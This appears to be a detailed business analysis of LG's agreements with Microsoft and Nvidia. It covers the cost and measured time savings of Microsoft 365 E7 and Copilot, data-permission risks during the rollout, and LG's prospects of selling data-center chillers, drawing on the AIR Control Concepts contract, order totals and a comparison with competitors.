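Microsoft and Nvidia compete most directly on robot models, where Nvidia is well ahead with LG. Microsoft's Rho-alpha might still interest LG for jobs that need a sense of touch, such as inserting connectors. The two companies conflict little in simulation, because Microsoft's toolchain uses Nvidia's software. LG could therefore run much of its Nvidia-based development on Azure without changing its tools, which is probably the simplest way to combine the two partnerships.

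Microsoft's most immediate contribution would be computing power. Azure was already running Vera Rubin racks by November 2026, before LG's own test site was due and more than a year before Cheonan's planned start in 2028. Once Cheonan is running, LG could still rent extra GPUs for large training runs instead of buying enough for its busiest weeks.

Microsoft's data software could be more valuable in the long run. LG's factories are in 14 countries and probably have machines of many ages and makes. Someone has to convert the machines' readings to a common format before a model can learn from all of them. There is little about this tedious work in Nvidia's agreements with LG. Microsoft has suitable products for it, and LG CNS has years of experience with Azure.

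But LG could look to other suppliers for much of what Microsoft offers, at least at the beginning. The cloud company Nebius was also among the first to offer Nvidia's data factory blueprint, and anyone can download the Physical AI Toolchain for free.

Changing suppliers would get harder as the amount of data grew. If each hour of recording included video from three cameras at 5 megabits a second, 500,000 hours would take up about 3.4 petabytes, more than four times the data LG Electronics says its factories accumulated in ten years. LG would be wise to agree on who controls the data and what moving it would cost before uploading the first petabyte.

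## What would Microsoft's software do for LG's office staff?

Microsoft 365 E7, the package LG plans to give its office staff, adds Copilot and tools for managing AI agents to Microsoft's usual office programs. In the best trial so far, workers who were offered Copilot spent a little over an hour less on email each week. It is much less certain whether that makes a company more productive.

### LG Electronics or the whole group?

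LG Electronics, which Nam names, is the more likely buyer. 이's phrase, 전사 사무직 (office staff across the whole company), would be an odd way to describe staff at a dozen separate companies. But the rest of 이's article is about the group, so the plan could extend beyond LG Electronics.

LG Uplus, another LG affiliate, has already used Copilot, and Microsoft has reported that 85 percent of employees there were satisfied with it.

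LG hasn't disclosed how many employees will use the software or a start date. Its total workforce is a poor guide to that number because many employees work in factories. By contrast, KPMG (2026), an accounting firm, gave its headcount of more than 276,000 when it announced a company-wide Copilot rollout in June.

### What is in the package?

E7 has been on sale since 1 May 2026. The table shows its main parts and their separate list prices, taken from Hwang of DigitalToday.

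| Part | What it does | List price per user per month |
|---|---|---:|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | Office programs, email, security and compliance tools | $60 |
| Copilot | AI assistant inside those programs | $30 |
| Agent 365 | Keeps track of AI agents and controls them | $15 |
| Entra Suite | Controls which systems people and agents can enter | $12 |
| **Bought separately** | | **$117** |
| **E7** | | **$99** |

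E5 was Microsoft's most expensive office plan until E7 arrived. E5 with Copilot costs $90, so the other two parts of E7 add only $9.

E7 also includes advanced versions of the security products Defender, which detects attacks; Intune, which manages laptops and phones; and Purview, which protects sensitive data. Neowin's *Microsoft debuts $99/month E7 tier for Microsoft 365 enterprise* also lists Copilot Studio, which employees can use to build their own agents. Someone in purchasing might build one that reads suppliers' delivery notices and warns the factory about delays.

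Agent 365 gives the IT department a list of agents, so that it can find the useless ones and shut them down. Agents are easy to make and then forget. In *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, Microsoft says it found more than 500,000 agents in its own offices. They gave employees about 65,000 responses a day, or on average one response per agent roughly every eight days. Many of them probably do nothing, but a forgotten agent that can still open company files is a security risk.

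### What would 10,000 users cost?

At the list price, E7 for 10,000 people would cost:

$99 × 12 months × 10,000 = $11.88 million a year

If those people already had E5, the extra cost would be $39 each per month, or $4.68 million a year in total. LG's current Microsoft subscription isn't public, and the figure of 10,000 people is only an illustration.

LG would probably pay less per user, because large customers negotiate. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available*, expects Microsoft to keep offering discounts to companies that commit early. But the final bill could be higher than the license fee, because building and running agents costs extra and that cost grows with use, according to SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026).

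Miller, an independent analyst of Microsoft's products, advises most companies to start small, with IT staff and people who already use AI heavily. This makes sense because an employee who never uses an agent gets little from Agent 365. LG's plan covers all its office staff, but its announcement doesn't rule out starting with a few departments.

### How Copilot uses a company's files

Suppose a sales manager asks Copilot what delivery date a colleague promised a customer. Copilot searches the company's files, emails and meeting transcripts through a service called Microsoft Graph. It sends the question and the passages most likely to contain the answer to a language model, which writes a reply based on them. Nobody has to train the model on LG's documents, because Copilot supplies the relevant passages with each question.

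Access to company data is a large part of what the license fee buys. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions notes in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) that the free version of Copilot can also answer questions and write text but has no connection to the department's data.

Copilot should find only what the person asking already has permission to open. That protects a company if its permissions are correct, but in a large company some usually aren't. For example, someone in personnel might have saved a salary list years ago in a folder open to all staff. The list would have done no harm while nobody knew where to look, but now anyone who asks Copilot about pay might see it.

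LG Electronics makes parts for rival carmakers, so a folder shared with the wrong people could reveal one carmaker's plans to the team that works for another. Before the rollout, LG would need to check who can open its folders and mark the confidential ones, which Purview can help with. It would also need to control what agents can open. Some agents act for a particular employee and use that person's access, while others have their own accounts and need their own limits.

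This work is slow, and much of it comes before employees save any time. LG CNS, which already advises companies adopting Copilot, could do some of it.

### Does Copilot save time?

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the newest experiment, studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some learned a set method for using Copilot in pairs, while others used it as they liked. Everyone had Copilot, so the experiment compares ways of using it and can't show how having it would affect LG's office staff.

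The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to 3,549 office staff between October 2024 and March 2025, then surveyed 1,716 of them and a comparison group of 2,535 colleagues who didn't have it. After adjusting for differences such as job and interest in AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

The size of that saving is doubtful because the licenses went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, nobody measured how long the tasks took before the trial, and employees estimated all the times themselves. The department also reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails, so the 19 minutes looks like an average per task. Someone who did all eight tasks would then save two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe.

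Another British ministry, the Department for Business and Trade, gave out 1,000 Copilot licenses for three months in late 2024. About 70 percent went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. The ministry used diaries, interviews and observed exercises, but had no control group. It found small time savings, mostly in writing, while some other tasks took longer with Copilot. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the ministry found no evidence of higher productivity. The trial may have missed an improvement.

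The strongest evidence comes from a study by Microsoft's own researchers and a Harvard economist. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Access to Copilot was assigned at random. Microsoft's programs recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, so the results didn't depend on workers' memory.

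Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Those offered Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours and answered about as many emails as before. They spent no less time in meetings, even though they used Copilot most there. They may have completed documents faster, but that result was less certain.

The same trial produced a more impressive number, 3.6 hours a week for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The researchers calculated it by dividing the average saving by the extra share of people who became regular users because they were offered Copilot. Their two results imply a share of about 36 percent:

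1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

This assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If they saved even a little, 3.6 hours is too high. A 2026 revision of the paper covered the second half of the trial and counted many more people as users, about 80 percent of those with access. They saved about two hours a week, according to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. The average for everyone offered Copilot barely changed, at 1.4 hours. This average is the better guide for LG because it plans to pay for all its office staff, including those who will rarely open Copilot.

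### Measured hours and reported hours

Many of the larger claims for Copilot rest on surveys. In a trial in 12 British government departments, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about two hours a week, across all their work. Dillon and colleagues measured a broadly similar saving on email alone. The British trial also had no comparison group to show how much time people would have saved without Copilot.

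The satisfaction figure from LG Uplus doesn't show how much time staff saved, because people can enjoy a tool and still misjudge how much time it saves. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a survey at a German research organization, has the same weakness. Staff there rated Copilot as useful for getting tasks done faster, but nobody timed them.

Measured time is also limited evidence, because Dillon and colleagues couldn't see what people wrote or whether they used the extra time well. An employee who sent careless emails faster would count as a success. Still, regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email, which should help with work that needs concentration.

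The trial also tested an early version of Copilot, between September 2023 and October 2024. Its language models have improved a lot since then, and agents can now do work that the old version couldn't. E7 might therefore save LG's staff considerably more time, but no comparable trial of the whole package appears to be public, so how much more is a guess.

### What could LG expect?

Suppose LG gives E7 to 10,000 people who already have E5, and each saves 1.3 hours a week for 46 working weeks. Together they would save about 598,000 hours a year. Dividing the extra license cost by those hours gives:

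$4.68 million ÷ 598,000 ≈ $8 per hour saved

An hour of an office worker's time normally costs far more than that, so the licenses could easily pay for themselves. But the calculation leaves out the cost of training, cleaning up permissions and running agents. It also assumes that employees use the time they save productively.

Use varied greatly between firms in the trial. At the least active firm, workers with Copilot used it in 6 percent of weeks on average, and at the most active firm in 75 percent. Construction and manufacturing firms had the lowest average, 27 percent, and telecoms firms the highest, 48 percent. Industry explained much less of the variation than the individual employer did, so these averages are only weak evidence that use would be lower at LG Electronics, a manufacturer, than at LG Uplus, a telecoms firm.

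The researchers couldn't see what the successful employers did differently. Training and management are likely explanations, and LG controls both. Its vague-sounding promise to work out a "way of working with AI" may matter more than the choice of software.

LG would also roll out Copilot much more widely than the firms in the trial, where the typical worker had only one close colleague with access. An employee can change how she handles email by herself, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to replace a weekly meeting with an automatic summary. Getting that agreement should be easier when everyone has the same tools. The trial offers little support for this yet, because workers with more Copilot users around them didn't change their meetings either, but even in that group most colleagues had no access.

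### Would buying software help LG sell chillers?

LG's plan to use Microsoft's software is the clearest commitment in the agreement, but LG would be paying Microsoft. There is no public report that Microsoft promised to buy cooling equipment in return. Nam and 이 describe the software and the data centers as separate parts of the partnership, and neither says that one depends on the other.

LG's later plans don't reveal a link either. *LG전자, 빅테크 협력 넘어 새 사업기회 발굴…'원LG' 전담 조직 신설* (박, 2026) reported in November that LG Electronics was setting up a Global Partnership Center to develop business with large technology firms across several affiliates. Its head, Jeong Su-heon, had attended the Redmond meeting. The article says the meeting covered cooling, power and IT equipment for data centers, and it doesn't mention office software.

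Microsoft has a reason to want LG as a customer. In January 2026, only about 3 percent of its more than 450 million business users had paid for Copilot, according to The Star's *Microsoft launches new US$99 per month AI-focused software bundle* (2026). A large Korean manufacturer that gave Copilot to all its office staff would be a useful example to show other companies.

LG's licenses probably wouldn't be enough to win it an equipment order from Microsoft. Three percent of 450 million is 13.5 million paying users, so 10,000 more would add less than 0.1 percent. The managers who choose Microsoft's chillers must also consider price, delivery and breakdowns, and a failed cooling system could cost far more than LG's licenses bring in.

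The two companies may have reached a private understanding, and the software purchase could at least create some goodwill. If LG wants more than that, it should discuss chiller sales with Microsoft before it signs a license contract, because afterwards Microsoft would have its own sale whether or not it bought any chillers.

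## Has the agreement led to orders, and what will decide it?

By 5 December 2026, neither LG nor Microsoft had announced a Microsoft order for LG's data-center equipment, and there was no credible report of one. But two weeks after the Redmond meeting, LG Electronics announced its biggest known cooling contract, with the American company AIR Control Concepts. LG chillers could reach Microsoft buildings through AIR even if Microsoft never orders from LG directly.

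### Would a Microsoft order be public?

LG Electronics' chief financial officer, Kim Chang-tae, discussed the third-quarter results with investors on 28 October. According to 박, he talked about cooling orders, new factories and Nvidia's approvals. The article doesn't mention Microsoft, though this would have been a good time to announce an order from it, since profit had fallen short of forecasts.

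LG keeps some customers' names private. In 2025 it won a large AI data-center project in North America, and in 2026 it began delivering and installing the equipment, according to *LG전자, 북미서 5GW AIDC 냉각 설루션 장기 공급 계약 따냈다* (미주헤럴드경제, 2026). *LG Electronics secures North American AI data center cooling deal* (Ko, 2026) quotes James Lee, who runs LG Electronics' heating and cooling division, on the company's "rapidly expanding experience in supplying leading big tech companies". Microsoft could be one of those companies, but no public evidence points to it over Amazon, Google or Meta.

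Eleven weeks is also a short time for a company to choose a new supplier of critical equipment, so the lack of an order is only weak evidence about the September agreement. It is stronger evidence about the longer relationship, because Microsoft first spoke publicly about working with LG on chillers in January 2025.

### The AIR contract

AIR works on large building projects in the United States and Canada, from design and purchasing to repairs. A subsidiary, AIR Mission Critical, specializes in data centers. Under the contract, LG will supply chillers for AI data centers with a combined capacity of more than 5 gigawatts. The two companies are also discussing coolant distribution units (CDUs).

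LG's long-term agreement to supply cooling for AI data centers sets terms for deliveries over several years. According to 류 (2026), in *LG전자, 美 '에어 컨트롤 콘셉트'와 5GW AIDC 냉각솔루션 장기 공급계약*, LG won't have to compete for each project. LG has no publicly known promise of this kind from Microsoft.

윤 (2026), in *[특징주] LG전자, AI 데이터센터 냉각 솔루션 공급계약 7%대↑* reports that LG has not disclosed the contract's value or duration. It is also not public whether AIR must buy a minimum quantity. Korean reports call the agreement a 본계약, a main rather than preliminary contract, but a main contract can still leave quantities to later orders. If AIR buys chillers only when its own customers order buildings, the total could fall below 5 gigawatts.

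LG compared the contract to about 5 percent of the growth in the world's data-center capacity next year. The research firm Omdia expects capacity to rise from 226 gigawatts in 2026 to 334 in 2027:

5 ÷ (334 − 226) ≈ 4.6 percent

The comparison overstates LG's share because it sets a contract lasting several years against one year of growth. If AIR took the chillers evenly over five years, LG would supply about 1 gigawatt a year, or just under 1 percent of that growth.

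Investors still bid up LG Electronics shares, which were up 6.9 percent, at 232,500 won, two minutes after the Seoul market opened on 6 October. That is slightly more than they reportedly gained on the day of the Microsoft and Nvidia news.

Ko said AIR's customers include "leading global data center operators", but LG has not named them. Microsoft is an obvious candidate. If it is one of them, AIR might install LG chillers at a Microsoft site, and LG would still record the order as a sale to AIR.

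### What is the contract worth?

As a rough indication, LG's running total of cooling orders rose from about 600 billion won in the first half of 2026 to more than 3 trillion won by the third quarter (roughly $430 million to $2.1 billion, at about 1,400 won to the dollar).

The total may not include the AIR contract. LG's orders had passed 3 trillion won by 30 September, the end of the third quarter, according to 박 (2026), in *LG전자, 가전·전장에 TV 회복…AI 냉각 누적 수주 3조 돌파*. 류 reports that LG signed the contract on 5 October, which would be too late. But 미주헤럴드경제 reports only that LG signed it "recently" and announced it on 5 October, and the signing photograph is undated.

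The total probably includes AIR. When Kim explained the jump in orders, he said the new contract was a long-term supply agreement, and AIR's is the only one of that size that LG has announced. LG may have signed it in September and announced it later. If the total excludes AIR, LG must have won about 2.4 trillion won of other orders in three months without announcing any contract large enough to explain them.

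If AIR is in the total, the increase puts a limit on what its contract is worth:

(3 trillion − 0.6 trillion) won ÷ 5 gigawatts ≈ 0.5 trillion won per gigawatt

That is about $340 million per gigawatt. This is an upper limit because it attributes the whole increase to AIR. Other orders in the third quarter, or a capacity well above 5 gigawatts, would lower it. The limit holds only if LG counted the full value of the contract at once. If LG counted only the first deliveries, the true price could be higher. The result is also approximate because LG says only that orders are "over" 3 trillion won.

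The price is at least plausible. If each chiller removes 2 megawatts of heat, a round number chosen for the example, cooling 5 gigawatts would take 2,500 chillers, not counting spares. Each would then cost a little under 1 billion won, or about $690,000.

### When will LG get paid?

LG records a sale when it delivers equipment, so the 3 trillion won in orders is mostly future revenue. 이 (2026, *LG전자, B2B·구독 '질적 성장'…데이터센터 냉각 솔루션 수주 3조원 돌파*) expects the orders to turn into sales in earnest from 2027, seven to nine months after LG books them. 문 (2026, *LG전자, 3분기 실적 부진에도 목표가 상향···AI 냉각솔루션 기대*) reports an earlier start, in the fourth quarter of 2026.

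Both can be right. An order placed in March 2026 would show up in sales between October and December, and one placed at the end of September would show up between the end of April and the end of June 2027. A long contract like AIR's would also spread its deliveries over years.

LG had aimed for 1 trillion won of chiller sales by the end of 2027 and now expects to get there sooner. That looks realistic, because delivering a third of the orders would be enough if most of them are for chillers. Most probably are, since LG Electronics told investors in October that its AI data-center cooling sales came mainly from chillers and that it planned to add CDUs and fan walls. 이 credits the jump in orders partly to CDUs, but no public CDU order is large enough to support that.

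### New factories

To supply the chillers, LG will build its first American chiller plant, in Virginia, and add production lines in the Korean cities of Pyeongtaek and Changwon. The Virginia plant should start production in the first half of 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *LG전자, 3분기 만에 영업익 4조…'코로나 특수' 때 1년치 벌어[종합]*.

Evertiq's *LG Electronics expands chiller production for AI data centers* (2026) puts the budget for the expansion at $110 million, roughly the same as the figure of about 150 billion won in Korean reports from early October. By 28 October the figure was 220 billion won, or nearly $160 million. LG probably raised the original budget to 220 billion, since the sites are the same and Kim gave that figure as the cost of the whole expansion. But one Korean report calls the 220 billion "additional", which could mean that LG will spend 370 billion in all.

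LG plans to add capacity in stages as orders grow. This limits its losses if they don't, but could leave it short of chillers if Microsoft suddenly wanted a large batch. AIR presumably has first claim on much of the new output. LG has not said how many chillers its factories can make.

### More orders, thinner profits

LG's heating and cooling division, ES, had third-quarter sales of 2.17 trillion won and an operating profit of 87.2 billion won. Commercial air-conditioning sales rose abroad, but the cost of handling new orders reduced profit, according to 박 (2026), in *LG전자, 연간 최대 이익 5兆 가시권…가전·전장 '쌍끌이'[종합]*. Those costs included new production capacity and extra staff, according to an article published three weeks earlier, 박 (2026), *LG전자 3분기 영업이익 7818억원…전년比 13%↑*.

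The ES division's operating profit was about 4 percent of sales, compared with 6.9 percent for all of 2025, when LG reported a profit of 647.3 billion won on ES sales of 9.32 trillion won. Some of the gap may be seasonal, because ES also sells ordinary air conditioners, and people buy many of those before the summer.

Orders worth 3 trillion won would earn LG about 120 billion won at the third-quarter margin, or about 208 billion at the 2025 margin. Both amounts are less than the 220 billion won LG is spending on factories, so the expansion makes sense only if many more orders follow. LG therefore has a strong reason to keep pursuing Microsoft, and perhaps to offer it a low price.

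Cooling is still a small business for LG Electronics. The whole company had sales of 23.8 trillion won in the quarter, according to its *3rd Quarter Results* (2026). Even if LG delivered all 3 trillion won of its cooling orders in one year, they would make up about 3 percent of annual sales at that rate. Operating profit was 782 billion won, against forecasts of about 1 trillion. Cooling was not the main reason for the shortfall, a large part of which came from LG Innotek.

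Stock analysts gave the agreement little weight. Of three brokers whose reports 문 summarizes, one raised its share-price target and two kept theirs. They expected cooling to improve results in 2027, but thought shipping costs and a slow season would reduce profit first.

### How much could Microsoft buy?

Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). On its January 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said about two-thirds of its capital spending in the previous quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and other processors. If that share held all year, about $57 billion would be left for land, buildings, power, cooling and everything else.

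Microsoft also said on the call that it had added nearly 1 gigawatt of data-center capacity in that quarter. At 4 gigawatts a year, and at the highest price the AIR contract suggests, chillers for all of it would cost:

4 gigawatts × 0.48 trillion won ≈ 1.9 trillion won, or about $1.4 billion a year

If LG won a tenth of that, it would gain about 190 billion won in sales a year, equal to 2 percent of ES's 2025 sales. A quarter would bring in about 480 billion won, or 5 percent. The opportunity in chillers is probably smaller, because Microsoft rents some of its capacity from companies that often buy the cooling equipment themselves, and some of its data centers need few or no chillers. CDUs, batteries and prefabricated data centers would add to LG's sales, but LG has less experience selling them to hyperscalers.

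A Microsoft order would help LG's reputation more than its finances, at least at first. AIR may already have given LG more chiller business than LG could reasonably expect from Microsoft in its first few years as a supplier.

### How do hyperscalers choose suppliers?

Microsoft doesn't publish a list of approved cooling suppliers, but large data-center operators tend to follow similar steps. Their engineers first compare a supplier's cooling machine with their specifications for size, noise, efficiency, controls and the water temperatures it must handle. They inspect the factory and watch the machine run at full load on a test stand. If it passes, they may try a few at one site. It makes sense to sign an agreement for many sites only after these steps, usually with at least two suppliers, so that a problem at one factory doesn't stop construction everywhere.

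LG is most likely to sell Microsoft chillers first. The AIR contract is better evidence about them than Nvidia's approval of LG's CDUs, because that approval doesn't cover chillers. An LG official told 미주헤럴드경제 that the company had met the demanding technical and reliability standards of very large data-center projects. Brad Hobbs, AIR's chief executive, called LG's chillers "a proven platform we can deploy with confidence", according to Ko. Hobbs has an incentive to praise them because he has just signed a contract for them, but AIR is also taking a risk, because it will have to answer to its own customers if the chillers fail.

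A hyperscaler can buy chillers itself and have a contractor install them, a method that suits LG's talks with Microsoft. It can also let the contractor choose chillers from an approved list, which suits LG's contract with AIR. If Microsoft approved LG's chillers, AIR could use them in Microsoft projects without a separate agreement between LG and Microsoft.

### An installer for the CDUs

LG's CDUs have much less of a track record than its chillers. The MOU that LG signed with the installer GS Neotek on 30 November could help build one. LG would supply chillers, CDUs and control technology. GS Neotek would install the pipes and cable trays, fill the system with coolant, test it and maintain it once the servers are running. The companies would agree on specifications while a building is still being designed.

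GS Neotek has worked on several large Korean data centers, including one for LG Uplus and one for the internet company Kakao, according to Voltgrid News. The partners want to begin with AI data centers for GS Group, a Korean business group that split from LG in 2005, then move on to hyperscale projects and overseas work, including in Asia. They have not named a project, a customer or a delivery date.

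A working installation at a GS data center would let LG show Microsoft's engineers evidence such as a year of temperature and failure records from real AI servers. But the project has no announced site, so it is unlikely to produce a year of records before 2028. GS Neotek would also be of limited use in Wisconsin or Atlanta, where Microsoft would need an American installer. AIR could fill that role if its talks with LG about CDUs succeed.

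### The competition

Several of LG's rivals have been selling to data centers for much longer. The table uses the companies' own figures. The rivals' figures date from 2025, so they are probably too low now, and they measure different things.

| Company | Main cooling products | Size of the business |
|---|---|---|
| LG Electronics | Chillers, air handlers, CDUs | Over $2 billion of data-center cooling orders by the third quarter of 2026 |
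| Vertiv | Chillers, air handlers, CDUs | $15 billion of undelivered orders at the end of 2025, including power equipment |
| Schneider Electric | Chillers, air handlers, Motivair's CDUs | $1.9 billion supply agreement with the data-center company Switch, including power equipment |
| Trane | Chillers, air handlers, CDUs | Nearly $8 billion of undelivered orders at the end of 2025, for all kinds of buildings |
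| Carrier | Chillers, air handlers, CDUs | Target of about $1 billion in data-center sales for 2025 |
| Samsung's FläktGroup | Mainly air handling and other building cooling | Samsung agreed to pay €1.5 billion for the company in 2025 |

Vertiv and Schneider are the hardest to beat on a complete package because they make both power and cooling equipment. LG would need LG Energy Solution and outside partners to match them. Trane and Carrier are more like LG because they also come from the air-conditioning business, but they have large sales and repair networks in the United States. According to Voltgrid News, Trane also has a CDU rated at up to 2.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity of LG's largest.

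LG is no longer the only big Korean electronics maker in this business, because Samsung bought the German company FläktGroup. FläktGroup already had data-center customers at the time, whereas LG has had to find most of its own.

The companies' sales to hyperscalers are hard to compare because suppliers rarely name those customers. Vertiv's orders must include a lot of hyperscale work, but its total doesn't show how much comes from Microsoft. Microsoft has not said which chillers it has bought for its Fairwater sites, and that would be the most useful information for judging LG's chances.

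### Why LG might win the business

Equipment makers are busy. Vertiv's undelivered orders at the end of 2025 were worth about one and a half times its sales for that year. Switch reserved factory capacity in its agreement with Schneider, which customers have little reason to do when machines are readily available. A buyer in a hurry may well accept a newer supplier that can deliver sooner, and Microsoft becomes less dependent on any one chiller maker with each new one it approves.

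LG's managers make a similar argument about the company's growth. Kim told investors that long-term orders had strengthened LG's market position and that the company was investing to keep up with demand. Lee points to LG's efficient chillers and its growing experience with large projects. Both have a commercial interest in making these claims, but the 3 trillion won of orders supports their claims better than any of LG's earlier announcements about Microsoft did.

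Local production should help too. Chillers are large and heavy, so making them in Virginia will cut shipping time and cost. LG said in October that the war in the Middle East had raised freight costs in some regions and that these might take longer to stabilize. It also said the stronger won had made exchange rates less favorable. Many of an American plant's costs would be in dollars, as are payments from American customers. Microsoft's engineers could also visit the factory without flying to Korea.

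Nvidia's approval of the CDUs matters less because several rivals also have it. Without it, though, LG would struggle to get its CDUs considered for racks of Nvidia chips.

### Why it might not

LG is late to this market. Some rivals got Nvidia's approval for their CDUs first, and Vertiv, Trane and Carrier have had years to learn what hyperscalers want. A chiller that fails in August can shut down servers worth far more than the chiller, so a cautious buyer will pay extra for a machine it already knows. LG's 4 percent margin leaves it little room to offer a discount. Vertiv reported an adjusted operating margin of about 20 percent for 2025, so it has much more room to cut prices to keep a customer. The two margins cover different products and Vertiv's leaves out some costs, but those differences wouldn't explain a gap of 16 percentage points.

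The shortage may also end before LG can benefit from it. Other companies are building factories too, and the Virginia plant won't start until 2027. By then Microsoft may have signed long-term agreements with other suppliers, like the one AIR signed with LG. Newer Nvidia racks that accept warmer water could also reduce the number of chillers each building needs.

Spending on data centers could also slow. Investors were already worried about this in October, as Fortune's headline shows. Microsoft could delay buildings or rent fewer of them, and it would probably cut orders from new suppliers first. AIR's customers might do the same. LG would then have new factories and fewer orders to fill them. Whether AIR would have to pay for chillers it didn't take would depend on terms that neither company has published.

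LG has a reasonable chance of getting some chillers into Microsoft data centers by the end of 2027, more likely as one of several suppliers than as the main one. The first batch could easily come through AIR or another contractor. A large direct order that also includes CDUs and power equipment is much less likely by then, because LG has not publicly shown that a hyperscaler uses its CDUs at scale.
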